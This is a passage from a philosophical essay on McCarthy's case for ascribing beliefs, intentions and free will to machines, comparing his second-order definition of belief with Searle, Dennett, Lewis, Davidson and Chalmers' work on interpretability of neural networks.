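4. The mind is then everywhere, and the theory cannot say what distinguishes it from thermostats and livers.

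McCarthy answered the third premise in a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He said he did not think that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He wrote that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system and when the beliefs satisfy suitable axioms. In his view, thermostats sometimes meet both conditions. For example, an adult can warn a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will trick it into believing the room is too hot, so it will shut off the furnace. The child can follow this because children already know how to reason about people with mistaken beliefs.

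This reply avoids putting minds everywhere, but it depends on what *someone* knows, and the second premise rules out that kind of dependence on an observer. Searle could also accept the advice about the candle as a metaphor. He thought it natural to say that a door "knows" when to open, because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but he denied that such remarks prove anything.

The two men also disagreed about how much a belief must involve. In his book *Minds, Brains and Science* (reprinted in part in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*), Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold and that it is "just right". Searle admired his courage. In the 1980 paper he had written that a real belief has content, conditions under which it is true, and a "direction of fit", meaning that a belief should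 match the world, whereas the world should come to match a desire. A real belief, he added, might also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

The thermostat has more of the features on this list than Searle allowed. If its reading differs from the room's temperature, we correct the thermometer, whereas if the room differs from the setting, the furnace changes the room. These are crude versions of the two directions of fit. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to believing something nervously or dogmatically. For this to rule out belief, Searle would have to show that nervousness and dogmatism are part of what belief is, and not just common in human believers.

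McCarthy's own test of legitimacy is hard to meet here, because the same belief tells us much more about a person than about a thermostat. If Ann believes that the room is too cold, she may fetch a sweater, close the window or say so when we ask, whereas the thermostat will send one message. Both take the room to be cold, can be wrong about it, and will act to make it warmer. McCarthy needs these similarities to be enough to count as belief.

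### Starting the numbers at two

McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to a thermostat by analogy with arithmetic. He used the analogy in the 1980 reply and developed it in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft of his popular article. There he compared people who deny mental qualities to very simple machines with someone whose number system begins at two. Mathematicians find that the system makes most sense with zero and one included, even though someone might say that you can't count things if you have none and needn't count if you have only one. Another draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, matches the thermostat to one and a stone to zero.

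The comparison with numbers helps explain why McCarthy discussed thermostats. We would have no use for numbers if we thought only about sets with one member, and no use for belief if we thought only about thermostats. But arithmetic breaks down without zero and one, because five minus five and five minus four would have no answers. McCarthy would need to show a comparable failure in a theory of belief that excludes thermostats. A plausible candidate is that such a theory must draw a line somewhere between thermostats and people, and any such line will look arbitrary.

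McCarthy noted that people came to regard zero as a number only late. They extended the concept of number because it worked better that way, which is a reason to extend the concept of belief too, if that also works better. It doesn't follow that thermostats had beliefs all along in the sense that Searle and everybody else already meant.

### Whether a thermostat can be wrong

Beliefs can be false, so anything that has beliefs must be able to misrepresent the world. McCarthy's example of a candle near a thermostat seems to show that a thermostat can do this. If the room is at 18 degrees and the flame heats the sensor to 25, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is too hot.

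An objector can describe the same event without attributing any error to the thermostat. The sensor is at 25 degrees, and the thermostat has registered this correctly. Its state depends on the sensor's temperature, and only we care whether the room is at the same temperature. The mistake exists only relative to our purposes, and the thermostat, which has no purposes of its own, has misrepresented nothing. The same objection applies to the electric blanket in McCarthy's 1983 drafts. Its instructions warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy held that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. The objector would keep them, because the control correctly registered the heat of the radiator.

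McCarthy's remark about cut wires begins to answer this. We are describing a temperature control system, and its purpose is to control the temperature of the room. The objector will reply that it has that purpose only because people built it and use it that way. But animals raise the same problem. If we say that McCarthy's frog mistook the lead pellet for a fly, we are relying on some idea of what its eye is for. The objector might appeal to natural selection, since frogs have such eyes because their ancestors caught flies with them. He would then have to explain why a state can be mistaken because of a history of selection but not because of a history of design.

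### Dennett's richer thermostats

Dennett tried to make belief independent of the observer without excluding thermostats. In *True Believers* (1981), he tested his claim that reliable prediction from the intentional stance is enough for belief, with the lectern in front of him as the example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He disqualified the lectern because we already knew what it would do and had chosen the beliefs to fit.

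But engineers also already know what a thermostat will do. Dennett thought it would be intolerable if the same thing were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He answered that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street without ascribing beliefs to anybody. They would still miss something real, because a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market.

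The Martians would miss very little by not ascribing beliefs and desires to a simple thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that helps to explain why. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. A single mechanical explanation already covers the thermostat's behaviour, so ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds no unity.

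Dennett agreed that the ordinary thermostat is a degenerate case. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaced the words in its supposed beliefs with letters: the A is too F, and if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The letters would stand for water and its level if the same control were connected to a float in a water tank, and for speed if it were connected to a train. McCarthy had observed that the structure of "the room is too cold" belongs to our language. Dennett added that even the reference to a room depends on which sensor and boiler someone has attached.

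Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat one step at a time. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more causes and effects, and makes the device harder to use for anything except keeping rooms warm. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, although others remain possible in principle. Dennett held that at that point we say it has beliefs about heat and this particular room.

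The improved thermostat could also detect the candle's effect on its sensor. If the sensor reads 25 degrees while everyone in the room is shivering, the thermostat has evidence that the reading is wrong. It would then be much harder to insist that the thermostat was right about the sensor and had no belief about the room.

Dennett's series of improved thermostats contains no step at which belief first appears, and his account doesn't need one. Searle would reply that adding cameras and motors makes no difference, since he held that a robot that has them and runs a program still has no mental states. He would then have to say what the improved thermostat lacks. His answer was the causal powers of the brain, but he left it to empirical research to find out which other materials might have them. Dennett would have to explain why a machine's states should be about something for the machine once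 we run out of practical ways to reinterpret them. We might only have one convenient interpretation left.

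## Second-order definitions of belief

McCarthy could easily list the thermostat's beliefs because it has only three states worth distinguishing. For a larger program, two people might propose quite different lists and each find their own useful. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* offers a definition of belief that sets out what makes one way of assigning beliefs to a machine better than another, without stating what a belief consists of.

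### Why not define belief by behaviour

McCarthy used the example of a polite man who thinks his acquaintance is thick-headed but never says so to show that a mental quality may have no effect on behaviour. He had two further arguments against behavioural definitions.

One argument against defining belief by a behavioural test uses an analogy with length. Suppose physicists define length by an operation with a platinum bar, and a few years later they accept an improved operation. If the old operation had been what they meant by "length", they would have rejected the change and said that the new concept was useful but wasn't length. They must already have had a concept of length that was more stable than either operation. By the same reasoning, we can improve a behavioural test for belief only if believing something is different from passing the test.

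The other argument, which he called the clincher for AI, is an "argument from design". Programmers build mental qualities into a program to produce certain behaviour. A programmer who wants an airline's program to stop selling seats on a full flight could have it record when the flight is full and check that record before each sale. She could instead give it a fixed stock of tickets, so that it stops when they run out without recording anything about the flight. Customers would be refused either way, so refusing them can't define the belief that the flight is full. The belief also doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a program with a bug may correctly record that a flight is full and still sell a seat.

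A behaviourist could dismiss the difference between two programs' beliefs if the programs would act alike in every possible situation, but the difference matters to a programmer who has to modify one of them. Only the program that keeps a record is easy to extend to tell callers which flights are full. McCarthy also cited Rudolf Carnap, who discussed how to find out what a robot means by a word and thought that examining its structure, where possible, was more powerful than watching its behaviour.

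### Judging a whole set of beliefs

If we know how a particular machine works, we can define its beliefs with a predicate B(s,p), a rule that determines, for every state s and sentence p, whether the machine believes p in state s. This is a *first-order* definition because it concerns only states and sentences. McCarthy called it ad hoc because we can't use a rule written for one program to determine what another believes.

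A general first-order definition would be a predicate B(W,M,s,p), covering any machine M in any world W. McCarthy wrote that he didn't see how to give one and thought it impossible, though he offered no proof. A remark elsewhere in the paper suggests why. Engineers can build the same information-processing system from relays, neurons or logic gates, so a general definition would have to recognise a belief in every form a machine might hold it in, including forms nobody has invented.

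His alternative was a *second-order* definition, a predicate about predicates. β(W,M,B) asserts that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that the beliefs agree with our ideas of what M would believe, and they may still be false. McCarthy listed seven criteria:

1. *Obvious consequences.* The machine's beliefs should include some of what plainly follows from them.
2. *Reasonable change.* New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in through the machine's inputs as messages or observations. The set should not change too rapidly.
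3. *Consistency.* The beliefs should conflict as little as possible, especially those that are purely analytic, meaning true or false by logic and definition alone.
4. *Rational action.* If we treat some beliefs as goals, of the form "It would be good if ...", the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better.
5. *Sincere communication.* The machine should believe what it asserts, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
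6. *Introspective beliefs.* We will sometimes want to ascribe beliefs about its own knowledge, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
7. *Economy.* Fewer beliefs that change less are better, provided they account for the same behaviour and internal changes. A predicate that fits a family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

The introspection criterion permits a type of belief but doesn't test anything. The other criteria can conflict. Economy favours leaving out obvious consequences, since a program that believes the flight is full does nothing different if it also believes that the flight is full or it is raining. Drawing obvious consequences can also lead a program from one contradiction to any other belief. If it believes both that the flight is full and that it isn't, it can infer from the first belief that the flight is full or the moon is made of cheese,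 and then from the second that the moon is made of cheese. Each step is obvious, so the criterion that a program should believe obvious consequences is workable only if the program stops drawing them early. McCarthy did not explain how to weigh the criteria against one another, and he thought they should remain rather vague even after further work.

### A box on a fish tank

We can apply the criteria to a small box that controls the temperature of a fish tank. It has one input wire from a temperature sensor and two output wires. When the input voltage is high, the box enters state High and sends a signal along its left wire. When the voltage is low, it enters state Low and sends a signal along its right wire. Otherwise it is in state Middle and sends nothing. In the actual world W, the voltage rises as the water warms, the left wire runs to a cooling fan and the right wire to a heater.

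Suppose three people propose belief predicates for the box. All three give it the goal that the water should be OK. They also include beliefs about the signals, because the box can't act on its beliefs about the water unless it also has beliefs about what its signals do.

| State of the box | Plain predicate | Padded predicate | Swapped predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (left signal) | The water is too hot | The water is too hot | The water is too cold |
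| Low (right signal) | The water is too cold | The water is too cold | The water is too hot |
| Middle (no signal) | The water is OK | The water is OK | The water is OK |
| Every state | Left cools, right warms | Left cools, right warms, Napoleon lost at Waterloo | Left warms, right cools |

The predicate padded with a belief about Waterloo fails only because it ascribes more than it needs to. The extra belief contradicts nothing, never changes and doesn't interfere with any action. McCarthy held that we should prefer the smaller of two predicates when the larger ascribes everything the smaller does and more, but the smaller accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state.

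The swapped predicate is harder to reject. Its beliefs are consistent, equal in number to the plain ones, and change at the same moments. They also make the box rational. In state High it believes that the water is too cold and that the left signal warms it, so it sends the left signal. Nothing inside the box counts against this reading, but it conflicts with the criterion of reasonable change, under which new beliefs should be observations of the environment. In W, a high voltage indicates that the water is hot, and the swapped predicate has the box respond by believing the opposite. False beliefs are allowed, but here the box would be wrong about the water and about both signals, and it would succeed only because its errors always cancelled out.

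The same box could be moved to a tank in another world, W′, where the sensor's voltage falls as the water warms, the left wire runs to the heater and the right wire runs to the fan. The box goes through the same states at the same voltages and keeps the water at the right temperature. But state High now occurs when the water is cold, so the swapped predicate is good and the plain one is not. Since M is identical in both cases, under a definition that left out W, the same predicates would have to count as good for both tanks.

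### What all the good predicates share

Several predicates, or none, may meet the criteria of a second-order definition. McCarthy's rule for individual beliefs allows for several by saying that a system believes p in state s if all the reasonably good predicates ascribe p to it in that state. The rule covers every machine, as the general first-order definition was supposed to do, but it does so by referring to all good predicates at once. It must also require that at least one good predicate exists. Otherwise, a machine with no good predicates would count as believing every sentence, because no good predicate would fail to ascribe it.

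Under this rule, some mistakes in judging predicates are harmless. If we wrongly accepted the padded predicate along with the plain one, the rule would still exclude the belief about Waterloo, because the plain predicate doesn't include it. But if we accepted the swapped predicate, the box would lose its beliefs about hot and cold water and about its signals. A looser standard for "reasonably good" therefore leaves a machine with fewer beliefs.

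McCarthy did not expect this to happen often, and he explained why by comparing the problem to solving a cryptogram. We guess the type of cipher and the meaning of some parts of the text, and we stop when our guesses turn the whole text into a plausible message. We can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but we almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short. In a cipher that replaces each letter with another, XQZ could be "cat", "dog" or "pen", but a page of text will almost certainly have only one sensible reading. Here β corresponds to the general idea of encipherment and B to the particular cipher.

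Like a very short cryptogram, the fish-tank box can be interpreted in more than one way. A fourth person might propose, like the objector in the case of the candle and the thermostat, that the box believes the *sensor* is too hot and has the goal that the sensor should be OK. This predicate fits everything the box does and ascribes no more beliefs than the plain one. If both predicates are good, the box believes only what follows from both, such as that something is too hot. McCarthy could reply that he prefers predicates that fit a family of machines, and that a controller that reads the water's temperature by infrared light may have no part that heats up. But this reply works only if we include that controller in the family.

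### Lewis and Putnam on mental terms

The philosopher David Lewis had already proposed defining mental states together by the roles they play. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis imagined a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, then recounts what each did. The names are new to his listeners, but the story defines them. X is whoever did the things that X does in the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

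Lewis treated words such as "pain" and "belief" as names of this type. In his account, the story is everything that everyone knows about how mental states depend on what we perceive, on one another and on what we do. Write this theory as T[t], where t stands for all the mental terms. Replacing the terms with variables gives T[x], which contains no mental words. The definition is then

t = the one and only x such that T[x]

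If physiologists discover which brain states fill these roles, it follows that those states are the mental states. Lewis thought of belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. McCarthy's B(s,p) has nearly the same form.

Lewis and McCarthy both define mental states by judging a whole system at once, and both allow that nothing may satisfy the definition. They differ about where the criteria come from. For Lewis, belief is a common-sense concept, so a definition that drew on specialist findings would describe a different concept. McCarthy wrote that his attitude to belief came from asking what ways of acquiring and using beliefs lead to intelligent behaviour. His criteria can therefore change as engineers learn more, just as physicists can improve how they measure length.

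Putnam's functionalism differs from both. In *The Nature of Mental States*, he offered it as an empirical hypothesis more plausible than identifying pain with a physical-chemical state of the brain, and he did not claim to derive it from the meaning of "pain". McCarthy noted that Putnam had also proposed what amounted to second-order definitions of psychological properties, in the 1970 essay *On Properties*. The essay opens with the view of the philosophers W. V. Quine and Nelson Goodman that science can do without properties and use sets instead. McCarthy's definition doesn't depend on whether they are right, because a set of pairs of states and sentences would serve as well as a property.

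Lewis came closest to McCarthy's list of criteria in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where he imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed six principles. One of them, that Karl should be interpreted as a rational agent, is McCarthy's criterion of rational action made more exact by decision theory. Under this principle, Karl does an action with the highest expected utility of those available to him. An action's expected utility is the total value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely Karl thinks it is.

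Another of the six, the principle of charity, requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. A crude version would give him our own beliefs wherever the other principles allow. For the fish tank, it would favour the padded predicate, since we believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and nothing the box does suggests otherwise. Lewis preferred a version that requires Karl's beliefs to be reasonable given his own evidence, and to include the errors we would have made in his place. This version rules out the padded predicate because the box has no evidence about Waterloo. It also rules out the swapped predicate because the box has evidence that the water is hot.

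In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also considered defective machines. He described a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. Lewis held that if a defect in one calculator changes what this state does, the state still means that the number is there, because that is how we interpret it in calculators of that kind. Similarly, suppose a factory fits the wrong type of sensor to one of its fish-tank boxes, so that the fan runs when the water is already cold. Taken alone, the box might mistakenly believe that the water is too hot, or it might correctly believe that the water is too cold and mistakenly believe that the fan warms it. If we judge by boxes of its kind, the plain predicate is right and the box mistakenly believes that the water is too hot. McCarthy's preference for predicates that fit a family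 gives the same answer.

The two men disagree more deeply about the world W. In the postscripts Lewis restricted his account to belief "in the head", the part that governs behaviour and depends on the brain. His example is Pierre, who has heard of a city called Londres and thinks it is pretty. The city is London, but Lewis's interpretation would ascribe the same beliefs to Pierre if he had been just the same and the city had been Bristol. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, called this the most explicit internalist strategy he knew. If we likewise count only what is inside the box, its beliefs must be the same in both tanks, so they can't be about hot water in one and cold water in the other. That may be the right account of what the box contributes to its own behaviour, but we need McCarthy's version to know what is wrong with the tank.

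### Whether there could be two right answers

McCarthy thought there probably wouldn't be radically different but equally good ways to ascribe beliefs to systems of practical interest. Quine and Donald Davidson are the philosophers most associated with denying this for people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy thesis holds that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe.

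Some of this indeterminacy concerns the words inside sentences. Suppose the box prints WATER HOT. WATER could name the water and HOT could apply to hot things, or WATER could name the tank and HOT could apply to tanks with hot contents. The message is true in the same circumstances either way. Lewis thought Quine's examples made it hopeless to deny that the parts of sentences are indeterminate in this way. McCarthy's definition largely avoids this problem because he did not assume that the machine contains the sentences in which we state its beliefs.

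A more serious difficulty is that we can ascribe a different belief if we also change what the words mean. If the box prints HOT whenever it is in state High, the criterion of sincere communication seems to support the plain predicate. But a defender of the swapped predicate can translate HOT as "cold". As Lewis describes it, Davidson's method works out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together and uses charity to choose between such readings. Charity rules out the swapped reading here, because on that reading the box would be wrong every time it printed the word. Charity helps less when no interpretation satisfies every principle. Lewis accepted that different compromises may then be equally good, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. McCarthy's criteria conflict even for simple programs, so he has to accept some of this indeterminacy too.

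Lewis denied that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. He wrote that a proof to the contrary would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints." This makes his uniqueness claim very hard to refute, because any counterexample becomes a reason to add a constraint.

McCarthy argued that if radically different ascriptions of belief were equally good, we would notice ambiguities we couldn't resolve in what our acquaintances believe. But we interpret our acquaintances by assuming they are much like us, so we would agree with one another even if the criteria allowed a different answer. A better test is a program that stores its beliefs as explicit sentences, because its designer knows what he put in. McCarthy admitted he would be "somewhat embarassed" [sic] if an entirely different set of beliefs fit his definition as well or better. The criteria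 are still too vague for anyone to carry out this test.

Lewis changed his view of what happens when several interpretations tie. In 1972 he said that if two sets of people fitted the detective's story equally well, X, Y and Z would name nobody. By 1983 he thought we could still speak of Karl's beliefs, counting either the beliefs on which the tied interpretations agree or, "more daringly", every belief that any of them assigns. The first option is McCarthy's rule, and it can leave a set of beliefs that no longer explains the behaviour. For example, the plain and swapped predicates agree only that the box in state Middle believes the water is OK. Under the second option, the box in state High would believe that the water is both too hot and too cold.

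### Davidson's artificial man

Davidson also raised a more basic objection to defining mental states physically. McCarthy reports that in "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson imagined an artificial man and argued that we couldn't define its mental qualities physically even if we knew every detail of its physical structure. Davidson concluded that psychology does not reduce to the physical sciences in any important sense.

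McCarthy thought the conclusion was true in one sense even without this argument. Engineers can build the same system from many kinds of element, so we can't infer from the laws of physics which information processes exist. In that sense, McCarthy said, computer science is no more reducible to physics than psychology is.

McCarthy took Davidson's arguments to show that mental qualities have no first-order structural definitions, but he thought the arguments didn't apply to second-order definitions. He conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing the mind to physics would turn out to be sketches of proofs that mental concepts need second-order or higher-order definitions. He hoped for a theorem showing that some second-order definitions don't reduce to first-order ones, but he didn't have one.

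This answer is incomplete because the criteria for β include "reasonable" change, "plausible" consequences and "rational" behaviour. Someone who doubts that we can define belief physically will doubt the same about rationality, and the second-order definition still uses that word. McCarthy can still keep what Lewis called minimal materialism, the view that two systems that are physically exactly alike can't differ in their beliefs. For McCarthy the two must also be in the same world, as the two tanks show. This view can be true even if nobody ever manages to write β in the language of physics.

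### An office that believes

A definition of mental states by their role applies to anything that fills the role, however strange. If fifty clerks did the fish-tank box's job by passing coded slips of paper, and none of them knew that the slips concerned water, the plain predicate would be good for the office as a whole but not for any individual clerk. McCarthy would have accepted this, since he listed corporations alongside dogs and thermostats among the things whose beliefs we can discuss.

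The example is a greater problem for Lewis, who meant his definitions to cover pain as well. Most people find it much harder to accept that an office could be in pain than that it could have a belief about a fish tank. McCarthy's definition avoids this problem because his glossary of mental qualities has no entry for pain or any other sensation. But it does not address the suspicion that only things that can feel have beliefs in the full sense.

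### Belief predicates for neural networks

The philosopher David Chalmers poses the same problem for modern AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observes that Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. An interpreter of an AI system can start from its algorithm, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment, which are in effect McCarthy's M, s and W. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would use these facts to produce a running list of what the AI system believes and wants, which amounts to computing B(s,p) as the state changes. He meets the conflict between consequences and economy, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would be infinite. He suggests recording only active judgments or the most significant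 attitudes.

Chalmers finds two principles in many philosophical theories of what mental states represent. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the other is that it represents what it leads the system to act on. McCarthy's requirement that beliefs come from observation resembles the first, and his criterion of rational action resembles the second. Researchers test neural networks in both ways. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to detect, for example, whether square e4 held a black tile. Such a probe gives B(s,p) for a single sentence p. The researchers trained it on positions where they knew the actual board, so the method uses the world W. Without the board, they could have found two patterns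 of activity without knowing which one corresponded to a black tile.

A probe might pick up a pattern that the network doesn't use. Chalmers therefore gives more weight to interventions, in which researchers change the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one. The network's moves then better suit a board with a white tile on that square, as we should expect if it acts on the belief.

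Some apparent beliefs do worse on McCarthy's criteria. Chalmers also discusses experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model would advise people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer with the Eiffel Tower, though that is a very obvious consequence of the tower being in Rome. McCarthy's criteria don't settle whether the model has a fragmentary belief or only a habit of completing certain sentences, but the failure counts against ascribing the belief without qualification.

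These methods mostly look for beliefs, but Chalmers argues that safety also depends on knowing a system's goals. It matters whether a system believes that a war has begun or is trying to start one, but both states would involve representing the war. Among McCarthy's criteria, rational action is the main one that separates beliefs from goals. To apply it, researchers have to find out what the representation causes the system to do.

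## Free will, intention and self-knowledge in machines

We can find out what a belief causes a machine to do by changing only that belief and seeing whether the machine acts differently. McCarthy used this idea to define free action. Changing a belief on its own is hard in the real world, where a change in one thing usually brings changes in others. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he dealt with this by defining some mental concepts only within a simplified theory of part of the world, which he called an *approximate theory*.

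### Exact inside a theory

Scientists usually define a concept by its place in a theory rather than in a single sentence, and they accept the theory if it fits many phenomena. McCarthy wanted to treat common-sense concepts in the same way, but with the stricter limit that such a concept has meaning only within its theory and cannot be defined more precisely than the theory permits.

McCarthy's example uses three quantities, x, y and z, and a fourth that depends on them, u = f(x,y,z), with f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, u is 3. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because it means changing x to 2 and keeping y and z as they are. McCarthy then supposed that x, y and z depend on the state of the world. In that case, even if u = f(x,y,z) is a law of nature, someone might argue that if x were 2, y would be 3, and so u might not be 5.

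Let u be the number of degrees by which a house is warmer than the street, x the heater setting, y the number of open windows and z the number of people at home, with u = 2x − y + z + 1. With one window open and one person at home, turning the heater up from 1 to 2 raises u from 3 to 5, McCarthy's two values. But a neighbour points out that whenever the heater is at 2, the family opens two more windows. Then u is 4 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the house is no warmer than before. The neighbour accepts the formula but denies that the heater could be at 2 with only one window open. This objection can't arise within the theory, because the theory describes the house by a list of separate values and lets us change any of them alone. McCarthy called this a *Cartesian product* structure, after the mathematical term for the set of all combinations of such values.

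In McCarthy's everyday example, one ski instructor says that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the knees were to blame. McCarthy thought they could agree because they share a theory of skiing, within which the question may have a rigorous answer. Lewis analysed sentences like the first instructor's roughly by imagining a world as much like ours as possible in which the pupil bent his knees, but neither instructor does this. McCarthy thought his own treatment might be better, partly because evidence for the theory can come from phenomena that the sentence doesn't mention, such as all the other falls the instructors have seen.

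McCarthy also sketched how an approximate theory T′ relates to a more detailed theory T. Whenever T′ applies to a detailed state s, some simplified state s′ must correspond to s, and certain quantities must have the same value in both, so that f1(s) = f1′(s′). T′ may also contain quantities that have no counterpart in T. The film records the position of the pupil's knees, which is a quantity in both theories, but it does not show whether he would have stayed upright with his knees bent, which belongs only to the theory of skiing. McCarthy concluded that a useful concept may seem to disappear when someone tries to define it by the detailed state of the world.

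### A program with two moves

McCarthy defined free action within a theory in which beings do what they believe will advance their goals. In this theory, a belief of the form "I should do X now" triggers the action. The action is free if the being would not have done X if its belief had instead been "I shouldn't do X now."

Suppose a chess program has to choose between capturing a pawn and defending its rook. It scores the capture at 1 and the defence at 3, stores the belief "I should defend the rook now", and acts on whatever belief it has stored. If we change "should" to "shouldn't" and leave the position and the scores alone, the program won't defend the rook, so its move was free. Now suppose that its king is in check, it has only one legal move, and a shortcut in its code plays a sole legal move whatever the program believes. Changing the belief would not change this move, so it was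 forced.

McCarthy's definition requires a theory of belief in which changing a single belief makes sense. Someone could object that a program that scored the defence at 3 would never have concluded that it shouldn't defend, but the definition doesn't require us to describe a world in which only that belief is different. A programmer can even make such a change by stopping the program after it has stored its conclusion, overwriting the conclusion and letting the program continue.

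McCarthy considered a similar definition of intention, in which a machine intends an action if it believes it will perform the action and believes it could do otherwise. He made this one axiom among several instead, because other accounts might be useful too. The philosopher David Armstrong wanted to require some commitment to getting the action done one way or another. An airline's program that believes it will print a ticket and believes it could refrain meets McCarthy's condition, but it meets Armstrong's only if it would try another printer when the first one jammed.

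### What an automaton can do

A machine that believes it could do otherwise needs some notion of what it can do. McCarthy and Hayes had already proposed one in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They treated the world as a system of interacting *automata*, devices that each have a state and exchange signals. The system is deterministic, because an automaton's next state depends entirely on its present state and the signals it receives.

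To find out what one automaton can do, McCarthy and Hayes imagined cutting its output lines and letting someone outside send any signals along them. The automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually bring it about, even if the automaton would not have sent those signals itself.

Their example has three automata, here called A, B and C, which all start in state 0. At each step, B adds to its state the signal from A plus twice the signal from C. Without outside interference, A sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while C always sends 0. The question is whether B could ever be in state 1.

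| Change at the first step | A sends | C sends | B's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A sends 1 instead of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C sends 1 instead of 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

B's state never goes down, so B will never be in state 1 if the system runs undisturbed. A can put B in state 1 but won't. C can't put it there, because A's signal alone takes B past 1. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees can heat the room to 25, because a long enough "too cold" signal would do it, but it won't send one. In this sense, McCarthy's complaint that a machine can give him a reservation to Boston but won't means that some sequence of the machine's outputs would book the seat, but the machine won't produce that sequence.

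McCarthy and Hayes concluded that what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system and not on what is inside it, and they admitted that this was counter-intuitive. They tried to make it more plausible in the case of people by treating a person as several automata, so that what he can do depends on where we divide him. If we divide him at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over. If we divide him where the nerves reach the muscles, he can't jump over a building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. They also imagined an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the part of the brain that holds his knowledge. If we divide him there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, though we would say he could dial that particular number if someone read it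 out.

Even the last cut doesn't explain the "cannot" in "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". If we kept narrowing the notion of "can", a man could do only what he actually does, and the word would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that there is no single best notion of "can". In *Free will and determinism*, a 1984 letter to Don Perlis, McCarthy conceded that the 1969 paper had invited "carping" because it didn't make clear how many different systems of automata our uses of the word require.

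They had good reason to want a program to apply this notion to itself. A program that decides by reasoning hasn't yet computed what it will do, so it can reasonably suppose that it can do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. The chess program has to consider the capture as something it can do in order to find out that the defence is better.

### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy (2000) returned to the subject in "Free Will – Even for Robots", which opens with his four-year-old daughter Sarah saying, "I can, but I won't." He distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them. What an agent can achieve usually depends only on its place in the world, but to know this, it needs an internal structure that represents facts about its own possibilities.

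McCarthy ascribed no free will to a car and a little to a chess program, because the program considers alternatives. But the usual program scores its moves one at a time and keeps the best. It doesn't consider them as a set, as a human player does when he notices that he has few good moves left and tries to get more room. McCarthy thought a program that played as well with a millionth of the computation would probably need this ability.

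He expressed the child's remark in two short logical rules. One is that if an action is possible, the agent can reach the situation that results from it. The other is

Can(Result(a,s), s) ∧ Result(a′,s) <good Result(a,s) → ¬WillDo(a′,s)

An agent in situation s won't do action a′ if it can reach a better result by doing action a. The chess program can reach the position that follows the capture, but it won't capture because it can reach a better position by defending.

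McCarthy gave this minimal example in reply to the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In *Voluntary Motion Biological Computation and Free Will*, Suppes had described voluntary movement as so complex that nobody could decide whether the underlying system was deterministic. McCarthy thought that free will didn't depend on complexity, and he agreed with those who say that adding randomness to a system doesn't affect whether it is free.

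McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divided a decision into two stages. The agent first works out which actions are possible and what would follow from each, then performs the one whose result it prefers. In his example, greedy John can do A1, which will leave him with two million dollars, or A2, which will leave him with one million. John always prefers more wealth, so the theory implies that he will do A1. His choice is deterministic, but to make it he had to consider the result of A2, which he was never going to do.

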